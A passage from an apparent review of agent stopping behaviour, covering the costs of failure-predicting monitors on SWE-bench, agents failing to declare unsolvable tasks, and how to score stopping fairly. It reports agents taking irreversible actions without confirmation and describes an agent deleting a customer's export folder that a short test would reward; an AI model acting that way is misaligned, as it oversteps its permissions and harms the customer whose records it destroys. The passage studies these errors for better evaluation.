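This is below 1 only if g > m + r, so the savings must exceed the monitoring cost and the lost successes combined. An expensive monitor can fail this test even if it predicts well. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, Claude Opus 5 was the best predictor of failure for runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6. It avoided 16.0% of the running costs, but monitoring added 44.9%, and the cost per solved task rose by about a third.

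The main version of Liang and colleagues' monitor cost very little. On part of the harder SWE-bench Pro, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, it reduced the cost per solved task by 24.2%. It did so by stopping 30 of the 69 runs that would have failed, but also 40 of the 144 that would have succeeded. Total spending fell by about 45% and successes by 28%, so the monitor saves more than it loses only if a solved task is worth less than 0.45 / 0.28 = 1.6 times its average cost without the monitor. A company that gains ten times that cost from each fixed bug would earn less with the monitor than without it.

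On SWE-bench Verified, the same monitor kept 99.0% of Luna's successes and cut the cost per solved task by 4.5%. By the same calculation, it pays for itself there if a solution is worth less than about 5.5 times its cost. But it caught only six of the 119 failures.

Other designers first decide how many successful runs they are willing to lose. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, set the share of successful runs that must survive, such as 90%, and then save as much computation as they can. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) limits the share of successful runs stopped by mistake and catches as many failures as possible within that limit. Such limits may not hold on new tasks. Liang and colleagues set their threshold to lose at most 5% of successful runs, but it lost 27.8% on SWE-bench Pro. Luna's successful runs were longer there, which gave the monitor more chances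 to stop each one.

### Tasks that have no solution

An unsolvable task is the clearest test of whether an agent stops too rarely. Ten of the 50 tasks in the October test against formal semantics were unsolvable. In one, the only truck in the destination city was missing. In another, a server had too little capacity for its traffic. The prompts included instructions for declaring a task unsolvable.

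Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that the models correctly declared unsolvable tasks unsolvable in only 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%). The rate was similar whether the models planned in advance (22 of 240) or acted online (10 of 120). More than half of the correct declarations by models that planned in advance came from a single task, in which the robot had no free gripper and could never pick up a ball. The models called a solvable task unsolvable in only one of 1,440 episodes.

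When online agents failed to recognise that a task was unsolvable, about nine in ten episodes ended with an inapplicable action. Many of these runs may have been short, but the agents had not decided to stop. On a real server, an agent that keeps trying could do damage it would have avoided by quitting. Newer models may recognise more unsolvable tasks.

Agents also make both kinds of stopping error on the same benchmark. Among 25 failures examined in *AgentAbstain* (2026), some agents did not try again after a single "not found" result, while others took irreversible actions without asking for confirmation. Telling agents to be more persistent, or more willing to stop, would help with one of these errors and probably worsen the other.

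### How to compare agents fairly

Evaluations should give agents the same tasks and the same maximum budget, and count everything the agents use toward that budget, including simulated calls, extra planners and monitors. The results then show any resources an agent saved, along with any successes it lost by quitting early.

A plot of the share of tasks solved within t steps, S(t), is more informative than an average. Quitting a task lowers the curve only if the agent would have solved it, and only from the step at which it would have finished. If two agents' curves cross, which agent is better depends on the step budget, and a single average would hide this.

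If someone needs one number, they can charge each failure the full budget B, whenever the agent stopped. The resulting mean equals the area above the curve:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{B-1}\big(1-S(t)\big)$$

In the example of 100 tasks, counting each failure as the full 50 steps gives an average of 35, both before and after the agent starts quitting its failures at step 10. If the agent also drops the ten solvable tasks, the average rises to (40 × 16 + 60 × 50) / 100 = 36.4. For Llama 3.1 8B on the planning games, with a budget of 40, adding the external check raises the average from 38.3 to at least 39.3, instead of lowering it to 4. Zhu and colleagues' recovery cost similarly assigns the maximum value to a failure after a fault.

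Counting an abandoned run as if it had used its whole budget gives no credit for quitting at the right time, so evaluators should report the resources used separately. They also need to know whether the agent could have succeeded. To find out, they can resume each abandoned run where the agent stopped, forbid the agent to quit, and let it use the rest of its budget. The share of these runs that succeed measures how often the agent quit a task it could have completed. Because the same agent may succeed on one continuation and fail on the next, a fair test resumes each run several times.

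Liang et al. and Lin et al. instead let every run finish, then calculated where a stopping rule would have ended it. This takes less compute, and it works as long as the rule doesn't affect the agent before stopping it. It would not work for an exit instruction in the prompt, because that can change what the agent does while it is still running.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) started agents partway through a task, from checkpoints where the evidence for finishing was either complete or incomplete. A policy called evidence-carrying termination reduced unsupported endings and never kept an agent working needlessly when the evidence was complete. But the agent recovered the missing evidence and then finished with support in only 17 of 66 runs from incomplete checkpoints. A low rate of premature endings is therefore not enough to judge an agent by, since an agent could achieve it by getting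 stuck.

The test set should include unsolvable tasks, with separate scores for recognising them and for persisting with solvable ones. Bi and colleagues average the two rates, so an agent that never closes a case as unsolvable scores 50%, the same as one that always does. This average can still mislead if agents can guess which cases are unsolvable without using the evidence. In their data, most aviation and vehicle-defect cases had no known cause, while most cases from other safety boards had one. A rule that looked only at the source scored 83.0%, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash at 79.3%. When scored within each source, the rule got 50% and Gemini 77.0%.

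Evaluators should also record whether the agent or the surrounding program ended each run, because a short run that the program cut off is not evidence of the agent's judgment. In one part of the data behind *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the program had terminated nearly half of the failed runs.

In the file task, suppose an agent stops before deleting exports and asks the customer first. It has not yet finished the move, so a test that ends that afternoon would record a failure. An agent that deletes the folder would pass the same test in fewer steps, unless the evaluator also checks for missing records after the nightly billing run.
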